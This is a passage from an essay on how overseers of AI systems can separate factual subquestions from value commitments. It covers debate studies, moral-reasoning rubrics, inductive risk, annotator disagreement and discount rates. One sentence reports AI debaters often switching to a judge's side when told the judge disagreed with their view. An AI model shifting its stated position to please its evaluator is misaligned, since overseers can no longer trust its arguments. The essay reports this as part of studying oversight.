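| Mistaken general belief (Carro and colleagues) | 20% → 44% | 38% → 34% |

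Debate helped every group, but it did not remove the influence of prior beliefs. Judges who began with a mistaken general belief about fusion or aircraft were still wrong more often than right after the debate. Each of those two debate groups had fewer than 50 people, and the improvement was statistically significant only when the two groups were combined. Among the COVID-19 sceptics, debate's advantage over a single adviser was also not statistically significant.

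A single adviser can make people's judgments worse. In Rahman and colleagues' study, only 49% of judges who started with the true answer kept it after an adviser argued for a false one. In the 2026 experiment, people who talked to a single adviser were no more accurate, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

AI judges may not benefit in the same way. In the same 2026 study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of the much smaller Gemma 3 4B from 72% to 48%.

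All these claims were either true or false. Carro and colleagues say they avoided value questions because changing a judge's mind about one does not necessarily improve the judgment. Several of the same researchers had tried such questions a year earlier in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025). AI models argued about 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion before an AI judge, so the study could not measure the judge's accuracy. For a given question, the judge picked the same side in about 85% of repeated debates, whichever models were arguing. The researchers inferred that the judge's prior views played a large part in its decisions.

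That is plausible, but one side of a dilemma may be easier to defend. Asking the judge for its view before each debate would have helped to distinguish these explanations. Factors unrelated to the merits also influenced the result. When debaters took turns, the judge usually favoured whichever spoke second. When researchers described the judge as disagreeing with a debater's own view, the debater often switched to the judge's side.

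An overseer can therefore use debate to check a factual subquestion, but shouldn't assume that the winner of a debate about a weight has found the right weight. Debate may still help identify which question the two sides disagree about. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had models examine the evidence together and either agree or isolate the crux of their disagreement. AI judges with less expertise then found the truth 62% of the time, compared with 49% after a standard debate. If the crux is a value commitment, the overseer can pass it to the people entitled to decide it.

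### Scoring moral reasoning item by item

Another approach is to score the reasoning behind an answer instead of the answer itself. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 moral dilemmas and more than 23,000 criteria for good reasoning about them, written by 53 experts, most with doctorates. A criterion might be that the response identifies everyone the decision affects. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to 3, and an AI judge decides whether a response meets it.

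Whether a response meets a criterion is mostly a factual question, and two experts who checked the same responses agreed well (a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The criteria also don't seem to favour either side. When experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas, the two sets had similar average scores, 0.53 and 0.55. So the scores can show that a model has left somebody's interests out of its reasoning, but not which conclusion is right.

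Agreement about whether a response meets the criteria doesn't show that the criteria are right. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, thought many were too specific, although the experts' instructions had asked for points that most good responses would include. They used AI models to rewrite the 44% of published criteria that seemed to break this rule. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3 for the same responses.

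This does not prove that the original criteria were unfair, since almost any criterion is easier to meet when it is more general. But we can learn little about a model's moral reasoning from a score of 71 until someone has defended the criteria. Choosing and weighting the criteria is partly a value commitment, and an overseer should treat it as one.

A scoring list can also include the moral verdict itself. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a list for a case in which a child refuses to donate bone marrow to save her mother. One "essential" item was a clear statement that nobody should override the child's refusal. A model that trains on such scores learns one side of a serious moral dispute as if it were a fact about physiology. Even with this item on the list, AI judges differed widely in how severely they marked down a response that argued for overriding her refusal.

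### Right decisions for other reasons

Overseers might hope to check only whether a system reaches decisions that people accept, and not its reasons. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how much people using AI advisers care about the reasons behind the advice. The 121 participants completed a questionnaire about their values and then read three AI advisers' advice on eight everyday dilemmas.

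One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for a presentation at work. For someone who ranked kindness to friends above achievement, the advice was as follows:

| Advice | Matches the person's values in | Share of choices, all dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Go, because your friend matters | Decision and reason | 31% |
| Go, because it will help your reputation | Decision only | 29% |
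| Stay home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself | Reason only | 40% |

Park and colleagues suggest that people may want advisers who share their values but offer a different perspective. Another explanation is that the questionnaire did not always predict what participants wanted to do. Two of the advisers recommended the same decision, so people who favoured it had to choose between them. Suppose participants cared only about the decision and, in 40% of cases, preferred the one the questionnaire had not predicted. If in the other 60% they picked at random between the two advisers who agreed, the three advisers' shares would be 40%, 30% and 30%, almost exactly what the study found. Asking participants for their own decision first would test this explanation.

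Under either explanation, participants did not noticeably penalise an adviser who reached the predicted decision for other reasons, since the difference between 31% and 29% was not statistically significant. The study measured which adviser people chose, not whether they then made better decisions.

An adviser's reasons matter more once it acts in situations that nobody has checked. An adviser that recommends going to the party for the sake of a reputation may recommend staying home if no colleagues will be there. An overseer can test for this by changing that one fact and asking again. Participants seemed cautious about letting an adviser act for them. On new tasks, such as replying to an apology or screening job candidates, they declined to use any of the advisers 12% of the time when the adviser would only give advice, and 38% of the time when it would act for them.

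### Seeing the choices behind an answer

If users often fail to notice an adviser's reasons, an interface could display those reasons prominently. The "conceptual multiverse" system of Ye and colleagues, described earlier, is designed to do this. It borrows from statistics, where researchers sometimes rerun an analysis under every defensible set of choices to see which choices change the result. The system generates a tree of decisions, runs checks on it (for example, that the options at each decision are distinct and that none is missing), and repairs the tree where a check fails.

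One of its three trials concerned AI alignment. Participants wrote instructions for how an AI assistant should respond to a controversial or risky request. They wrote them first after comparing four sample answers, a common way to collect training data, and again after working through the tree. Only 15 people took part across the three trials, and everyone used the tree last, so any improvement could have come from having a second attempt.

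The tree shows how someone could reach an answer, but it doesn't show how an ordinary chatbot reached its own. An overseer can use the tree to find commitments worth asking about, but to learn which of them influenced the chatbot, the overseer needs other tests, such as changing one fact at a time.

### How the cost of error enters a factual report

Dividing the work this way assumes that experts can answer the factual parts without making value judgments of their own. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that they cannot. Evidence never makes a scientific claim certain, so a scientist must decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accept it. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner noted that we would want much more confidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the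 risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk.

Suppose a monitoring tool estimates a 12% probability that two medicines would cause a dangerous drop in a particular patient's blood pressure. The tool warns of a danger only if the probability is above a threshold. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is, as it did for annotators deciding whether a dog broke the rules. If a missed danger is m times as bad as a false alarm, a warning is worthwhile when p × m > 1 − p, which simplifies to p > 1/(1 + m), where p is the probability of danger.

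| Alarm threshold | How many times as bad a missed danger is | Report when the probability is 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | "Danger detected" |
| 20% | 4 | "No danger detected" |

The two reports contradict each other even though they are based on the same evidence and probability. A doctor who sees only "no danger detected" has accepted someone else's judgment of how bad it is to miss a danger.

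Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject claims. They can report probabilities and leave the decision to the people who will act on them. He pointed out that the same vaccine might be used on children or on animals, so no single standard of proof would suit everyone who relied on the result. On this view, the tool should report 12%, and each doctor or patient can apply their own threshold.

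Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 12% has still accepted the claim that the probability is 12%. Jeffrey answered that being 12% confident of something is not the same as accepting a claim about one's confidence. Even if Jeffrey is right, the scientist still has to arrive at the 12% somehow.

Heather Douglas took up this point in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). One of her examples is research on whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Pathologists looking at the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed malignant tumours. Counting borderline slides as malignant makes regulators more likely to restrict a harmless dose, while counting them as benign makes regulators more likely to permit a harmful one. Pathologists have to classify the slides before anyone can calculate a probability, so the consequences of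 error matter earlier than Jeffrey allowed.

The same thing could happen with the monitoring tool. Suppose it relies on the records of 100 similar patients, of whom 4 clearly had a dangerous drop in blood pressure and 8 were borderline. The estimated probability is 12% if the borderline cases count as dangerous and 4% if they do not. With a threshold of 5%, that choice determines whether the tool raises the alarm, even though the person who classified the records may never have thought about thresholds.

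Douglas allows values to influence how much evidence experts require, but not to count as evidence. A pathologist may classify a doubtful slide as malignant because missing a cancer would be worse than a false alarm, but may not ignore an unambiguous slide because the result would be inconvenient.

Jeffrey's advice still helps with every choice that an expert can report. The tool could give both figures, 4% and 12%, and show that the difference depends on how 8 borderline records are classified. Nobody can do this for each of the thousands of small classifications behind an AI system's training data. Overseers can instead reclassify the doubtful cases in each direction, see which conclusions change, and report those.

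### Signs that someone has presented a value as a fact

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) uses the term "values laundering" for hiding a normative choice behind an algorithm's apparent neutrality, and notes that critics have made the same complaint about scientific advice to governments. It recommends that, where a decision turns on contested values, AI should clarify what people are deciding and leave the decision to them. Several signs suggest that an AI system or an expert has done the opposite:

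- The conclusion uses a word like "safe", "significant" or "acceptable" without giving a threshold.
- The report moves from findings to a recommendation without stating a weight, and a different reasonable weight would reverse the recommendation.
- Two experts accept the same figures but report opposite findings.
- Nobody can describe any evidence that would change the answer.
- All the doubtful cases count in the same direction, and the report does not explain why.
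- The answer addresses an easier question than the one the user asked. In an example from Ye and colleagues, someone asks whether we should fear death and a chatbot replies that fearing it isn't useful.

These are reasons to ask a further question, but they don't prove that anyone has hidden anything. For example, if a regulator has publicly defined "safe" as fewer than one serious reaction in 10,000 patients, a pharmacist can check a chatbot's claim that a medicine is safe. People who think the limit is too lax should raise that with the regulator.

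Overseers should also look for the opposite mistake, which is presenting a fact as a value. For example, a user might ask a chatbot how often each of two medicines causes liver damage, and the chatbot might reply that the choice between them is personal. The choice may well be personal, but the user needs the figures to make it.

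## Finding out what a disagreement is about

Two overseers may disagree about a chatbot's answer because one pressed the wrong button or because they weigh the value of a life differently. A spreadsheet of their verdicts looks the same in both cases, even though they can correct a wrong click in seconds and may never resolve a difference in values.

In the 1940s the philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. People disagree in belief when they cannot both be right about how things are, and in attitude when they favour different things and cannot both have their way. In one of Stevenson's examples, a union representative says a company ought to raise wages, and the company's representative says it ought not to. They may disagree in belief about the cost of living, but their dispute is ethical because one favours the wage rise and the other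 opposes it.

Stevenson thought such a dispute ends when the attitudes agree, even if some beliefs still differ. The company might raise wages to avoid a strike while still rejecting the union's figures. Evidence can end the dispute only if it changes a belief that someone's attitude depends on. Whether the attitude depends on that belief is a factual subquestion about the person's psychology, so it can be tested.

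### Five causes, in order

Suppose two moderators of a town's online forum disagree about whether to remove a post that says the tap water is unsafe. They could check for five possible causes:

| Possible cause | Test | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Careless error: one of them misread the post | Show it to them again later, mixed with other posts | Correct the record |
| Different readings: they mean different things by "unsafe" | Ask each to state the question without that word | Reword the rule and ask again |
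| Different factual beliefs: only one of them thinks the water contains lead | Ask what each would do if a test found lead, and if it found none | Look for evidence |
| Different weights: they care to different degrees about free speech and false alarms | Fix the facts, then vary the amount of harm until each changes their answer | Use a procedure that both accept |
| Different conventions: one deletes bad posts and the other hides them | Ask if each would adopt the other's practice if every moderator did | Pick one and announce it |

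The order matters because a cause earlier in the list can be mistaken for a later one. For example, a moderator who misread the post may seem to care unusually little about false alarms. Finding one cause also doesn't rule out others, since the moderators might agree about the lead and still give free speech different weights.

Showing people the same item twice can also reveal that they have no opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends excluding or giving less weight to annotators who answer only because the task requires an answer, and treats unstable answers as a sign of this. Suppose 100 annotators split evenly over a response. If 95 of them give the same answer a month later, there are probably two camps. If only 50 do, their answers are no more consistent than random ones would be.

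To test whether people are reading a word differently, David Chalmers's 2011 paper *Verbal Disputes* suggests banning the word and seeing whether they can still find something to disagree about. In William James's well-known example, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving to stay on the far side, and people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. Without the words "go round", they agree that he passes to the north, east, south and west of it and that he never gets behind it, so they have nothing left to argue about.

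The moderators' dispute would be verbal in the same way if by "unsafe" one meant "over the legal limit for lead", the other meant "likely to make someone ill", and they agreed on whether each was true. They would still have to choose a meaning if the forum's rules banned false claims that something is "unsafe".

Chalmers allows that some words may be too basic to replace, and "ought" may be one of them. Two moderators who are barred from saying "ought", "wrong" or "acceptable" could run out of words without settling anything. Stevenson's distinction helps in that case, because if one would still delete the post and the other would leave it up, they disagree about more than words.

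Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, tried to hold a factual belief fixed. They showed 1,120 American Democrats and Republicans false headlines and told them fact-checkers had established that the headlines were false. Democrats wanted social media companies to remove 69% of the headlines, compared with 34% for Republicans.

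Participants still rated about a fifth of the headlines as accurate, so the researchers also looked only at answers from people who accepted that a headline was false. Among these answers, Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want the headline removed. Most of the gap therefore didn't come from beliefs about whether the headlines were true. It may still have involved other factual beliefs, such as how many readers a headline would mislead.

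The experiment allowed a check on participants' stated weights, because each participant saw one headline that favoured their own party and one that favoured the other. Democrats wanted to remove 75% of the headlines that favoured Republicans but only 64% of those that favoured Democrats, while Republicans showed no such difference.

### Why annotators disagree

Disagreement is common even among people who apply the same rules. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.3 million entries in the moderation logs of 24 Reddit communities and found that moderators disputed one case in seven. Many disputes concerned trolling and similar behaviour, where moderators had to guess what a user intended. The user's intent is a factual subquestion, but often nobody can answer it from the post.

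*ToxiREX* (2026), a collection of annotated Reddit threads, examines the causes of some of its annotators' disagreements. Three annotators independently recorded what each of 47 English comments implied. They then compared answers, corrected their own errors and sorted the remaining differences.

| Result | Whom the comment is about | What kind of claim it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer from the start | 68% | 38% |
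| Error | 6% | 11% |
| Different answers, all correct | 11% | 23% |
| Different but reasonable views | 13% | 15% |
| Unresolved, at least in part | 2% | 13% |

Most of the apparent disagreements about who a comment referred to either involved an error or had more than one correct answer. The "different but reasonable views" were usually different interpretations of the comment, not different values. The sample is small, and the annotators were judging their own disagreements, so they may have been generous about what counted as reasonable.

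Preference data show a different mixture. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two collections in which several annotators had compared the same pairs of chatbot responses. Annotators disagreed about 39% of the pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. The researchers assigned causes to samples of these disagreements, often more than one to a pair:

| Cause | First collection | Second collection |
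|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |

Someone who asks whether to give a gold or a silver necklace may want an answer of 53 words or one of 356, and neither preference is a mistake. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites this study as showing that annotation error explains fewer than 25% of the disagreements. But the category behind that figure covers mistakes in the chatbots' responses, which annotators may have missed or judged more or less harshly, so it does not measure how often annotators were careless.

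In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) try to find out why annotators disagree from their labels alone. They recommend better training when annotators misunderstand the task, clearer rules when the rules are ambiguous, and deliberation when annotators' values differ. Their software looks for a short list of features, such as "the chatbot changes the subject", that predicts which responses a given annotator will call unsafe.

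They applied it to 350 conversations that 123 people had each rated. Some annotators had called a response unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, although the instructions were to rate only the chatbot. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, which the rules did not clearly allow or forbid. When a user said the Earth was flat and the chatbot responded kindly before changing the subject, millennials tended to rate the response unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it.

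The method needs no new answers, but it cannot always tell the three causes apart. An annotator who marks down every conversation with a harmful user may have misread the instructions, or may believe that a chatbot should not talk to such people at all. The labels fit both explanations, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about inferring goals from behaviour applies here too. The software also made errors, predicting between 71% and 83% of the labels correctly in tests on AI annotators.

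Asking annotators for their reasons would help, though it takes time. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) had 30 online workers explain how their backgrounds affected their judgments of fairness. Participants spent an average of 32 minutes on a task with two rounds of labelling, and the reflection led some to change their views. People may also invent reasons after making a judgment, so their explanations are worth checking against a new case.

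Another approach is to remove ambiguity first and see what disagreement remains. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), researchers used about 50 trial items to find and fix gaps in their guidelines, then had five people label each item. All five labels differed on only about 1% of items, which the researchers take as evidence that unclear guidelines were not the main problem. The trial is a good idea, but the inference is weak, because a rule with two possible readings would split five people into two groups rather than produce five different labels.

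Sometimes the item being judged does not contain enough information. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) discusses a comment that some unnamed people had "completely lost touch with reality" and were destroying what "we" had built. AI agents that prioritised preventing harm favoured removing it, and agents that prioritised free expression favoured keeping it. The disagreement may have come from a conflict of values or from missing information, since a moderator who knew who "these people" were might have found it easy to decide. The paper acknowledges that its method cannot distinguish between these explanations.

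Greater expertise does not guarantee agreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that qualified psychiatrists could not reliably agree on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate, and attributes the disagreement to their different professional frameworks.

### Predicting which cases people will dispute

Developers would like software to flag disputed cases so that they can collect more opinions on them. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict whether four annotators would differ about which values lay behind an argument. The best model scored 0.80 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scored 0.51. Models that predicted each annotator's answer and then compared the predictions did worse than guessing, scoring at most 0.36.

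Ordinary reward models are bad at detecting which pairs of responses people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models' scores were closer together for pairs that annotators strongly disagreed about than for pairs they agreed about. When given one pair of each kind, the models identified the disputed pair 40% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The best models that predicted a range of scores were right 62% of the time on one dataset and 65% on the other.

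A model's confidence can also mislead. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a content moderation model may be most confident about the posts that people dispute, such as satire and reclaimed slurs. A company that sends human reviewers only the posts the model is uncertain about could then miss the disputed ones.

### The discount rate

Economists have long disagreed about how much future benefits should count, and a formula helps identify what they disagree about. At a discount rate of r, a benefit worth B in t years is worth B/(1 + r)ᵗ today. The choice of rate largely determines how much it makes sense to spend now on preventing climate damage a century away.

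The Ramsey rule, named after the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey, divides the rate into parts:

r = δ + η × g

Here δ is impatience, the rate at which people's welfare counts for less merely because it comes later, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. Aversion to inequality, η, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

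| Impatience (δ) | Aversion to inequality (η) | Growth (g) | Discount rate | Value today of $1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 2% | 2% | $138,000 |
| 1.5% | 1 | 2% | 3.5% | $32,000 |
| 0% | 2 | 2% | 4% | $20,000 |
| 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |

Economists who use the top and bottom rows agree completely about growth, but the one using the top row values the future benefit about 29 times as highly. The top row assumes no impatience. After a century of 2% growth, people are about 7.2 times as rich, so a dollar counts for 1/7.2 as much, and the $1 million benefit is worth about $138,000.

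How much the economy will grow is a factual subquestion, and how impatient a government should be is a value commitment. When people disagree about η, they need to check whether they mean the same thing by it. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) points out that some people use η for how much society should mind inequality, and others for how people actually prefer to spread their spending over time. Researchers can measure people's spending preferences, but that would not settle how much society should mind inequality.

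In 2014 Drupp and colleagues surveyed academics who had published on discounting. Of the 627 they contacted, 197 responded in time, and 185 of these gave numbers.

| | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience | 0.5% | 0% to 8% |
| Aversion to inequality | 1 | 0 to 5 |
| Growth | 1.6% | −2% to 5% |
| Recommended discount rate | 2% | 0% to 10% |

The experts also gave the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending, and 2% was within that range for 77% of them. This is partly because a range is easier to agree on than a single figure, and partly because differences in the parts can cancel out. An expert who chooses 0%, 1 and 2% for the three parts gets a rate of 2%, and so does one who chooses 1%, 0.5 and 2%. If both later lower their growth forecast to 1%, their rates become 1% and 1.5%.

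The formula also leaves out much of what the experts considered. Only 36 of them recommended the rate that the Ramsey rule gives for their own answers. On average, the rule gave a rate 1.2 percentage points higher than the experts recommended. Some explained that uncertainty about growth justifies a lower rate, or that nature will become more valuable as it becomes scarcer. Others rejected the whole approach of adding up welfare over time.

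Some of the experts also seem to have been answering different questions. Drupp and colleagues asked how much the rate should depend on justice towards future generations and how much on the returns from financial assets. Experts who relied entirely on financial returns tended to recommend a rate about 2 percentage points higher than those who relied entirely on justice. A government could ask its advisers which of these they are relying on before asking them for a rate.

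Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, later put similar questions to philosophers, who also strongly supported a rate of 2% but had different views on how climate policy should take account of ethics. Only 29 philosophers took part, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*. A finance ministry could reasonably adopt 2% based on these surveys, but it should also record the components of the rate so that later officials know what to reconsider if growth slows.

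### A referee for hostile experts

The economists answered privately, and nothing immediate depended on their answers. Separating out the facts is harder when experts are arguing in public. In the 1960s and 1970s the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a "science court", in which opposing scientists would present their cases to scientist judges. The judges would rule only on facts and leave policy to others. A referee would first need to have both sides list the facts they disagreed about.

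Mazur and colleagues describe an attempt to do this in a dispute over high-voltage power lines in New York and Minnesota. Allan Mazur acted as referee between two scientists who thought the lines might be dangerous, Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, and four experts who had argued that they were not. Marino and Becker began with three claims:

1. Fields like those around the lines can cause biological effects in people.
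2. The lines are likely to cause such effects.
3. Nobody can show that the effects are harmless.

The other experts objected that nobody could test these claims. "Biological effects" could mean almost anything, "likely" had no threshold, and refuting the claim that fields *can* have effects would require ruling out every possible effect. Marino and Becker then wrote a more specific list. They predicted that people who lived with a particular type of line for as little as five years would differ from other people in growth, stress, behaviour, and their nervous and cardiovascular systems, and they gave examples of what to measure.

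One expert still found the new list too vague and suggested improvements, but two found it specific enough to say they disagreed. The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding. Marino and Becker had thought that one opponent considered biological effects impossible, but he told Mazur that he did not.

Mazur calls the separation largely successful. Marino and Becker, who were parties to the dispute, co-wrote the account, though Mazur says they worked independently during the exercise. The attempt broke down at the next stage, when the experts who defended the lines refused to debate. One feared that a debate would give Marino's arguments undeserved credibility, and another feared that an untried court might "go wrong". They had little to gain, since the existing procedures already favoured their side.

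Even agreement about health effects would not have ended the wider dispute. Farmers also objected that utility companies could force them to sell land, and some opponents did not want the nuclear plants that the lines might encourage. Mazur thought the factual work was still worth doing for members of the public who had not yet taken a side. That seems right, and it suggests that a referee should seek funding and cooperation from those people as well as from the two sides.

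### Whether agreed facts would end moral disagreement

Nobody found out how much of the power line dispute would have remained if the two sides had agreed about the facts. Philosophers have asked the same question about moral disagreement in general. If every moral disagreement depended on ignorance, confusion or bias, evidence and careful thought could in principle end them all. Moral realists often hope this is at least roughly true, while their critics look for counterexamples.

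Richard Brandt studied the ethics of the Hopi people of Arizona in the 1940s. Hopi children sometimes played with captured birds so roughly that the birds' legs broke or the birds died, and the adults Brandt spoke to saw little wrong with it. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, such as a belief that birds feel no pain or are rewarded after death, but found none. He concluded that the Hopi and most other Americans probably had a basic disagreement about how much animal suffering matters.

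Michele Moody-Adams replied that Brandt had not ruled out different understandings of the act itself. In terms of the five tests, Brandt had asked about factual beliefs without first making sure that both sides were judging the same thing. Her doubt is reasonable when applied to one researcher's interviews, but if critics can always suggest another difference in understanding, no evidence could ever show that a disagreement is basic.

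John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008) discussed an experiment in which Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett sent employers across the United States letters from an invented job applicant who admitted to killing a man in a fight. The man had slept with the applicant's fiancée and boasted about it in public. Southern and western employers replied more sympathetically than northern ones. They were no more sympathetic to an applicant who admitted to stealing cars, so they were not simply more forgiving of crime. Doris and Plakias argued that both groups knew the same facts and that no obvious bias or confusion explained the difference.

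Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser (2010) doubted that this case shows a basic moral disagreement. People in the two regions may have different beliefs about what happens to a man who ignores an insult. This is plausible because Nisbett and Cohen themselves trace the southern culture of honour to herders who had little protection from the law and needed a reputation for fighting back. A researcher could test it by asking about an insult that nobody else will ever hear of. If southerners still thought violence was more justified than northerners did, beliefs about deterrence would not explain the difference.

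Fraser and Hauser preferred evidence from a rural Mayan community whose members, unlike most people in earlier studies, did not judge harmful actions worse than equally harmful omissions. It is harder to think of a factual belief that would explain that difference.

None of these cases involves anything close to full information and perfect reasoning, so a realist can always say that more thought would bring agreement, or that one side is mistaken. But it would be very optimistic to plan on moral disagreement disappearing. Participants in Appel and colleagues' study still disagreed after accepting the fact that seemed most relevant. A mediator doesn't need to know how often this happens in general, because they can check the dispute at hand.

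### When to resolve, vote or keep both answers

Careless errors and misreadings are nearly always worth correcting. A factual disagreement is worth resolving only if the answer could change what somebody does. At a discount rate of 2%, preventing $1 million of damage 100 years from now is worth $138,000 today, and at 5.5% it is worth $4,700. If prevention costs $2,000, officials should pay for it at either rate and don't need to settle the argument. If it costs $50,000, the decision depends on the rate, and they should find out which parts of the rate they disagree about.

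A vote is suitable when the remaining disagreement is about weights and one answer has to apply to everyone. People need to agree on the voting rule beforehand. Before voting, they can also follow Drupp and colleagues and ask which answers each person could accept, since the acceptable ranges may overlap even if the preferred answers do not. A vote cannot settle whether the water contains lead. If the moderators must act before the test results arrive, they can use their best estimate of the probability that it does and reconsider later.

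Keeping both answers makes sense when people can act on them separately. For example, a chatbot can give one user a short answer and another a long one. Developers should also keep disagreements about values in their training data, along with the reasons behind them, because a majority label would hide them. They should not treat a disproved factual claim as another point of view.

Keeping every answer can also favour one side. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding minority groups' safety rules to the majority's, so that a system flags anything any group considers unsafe. This protects groups that a majority would outvote, but it lets any group restrict what the chatbot says to everyone and lets no group loosen those restrictions. Developers who adopt this approach are choosing caution over openness, and people who value openness have a reason to object.

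The forum's moderators cannot both delete the post and leave it up. But if one mainly wants to prevent a false alarm and the other mainly wants to let residents speak, they could leave it up and attach the results of the water test.
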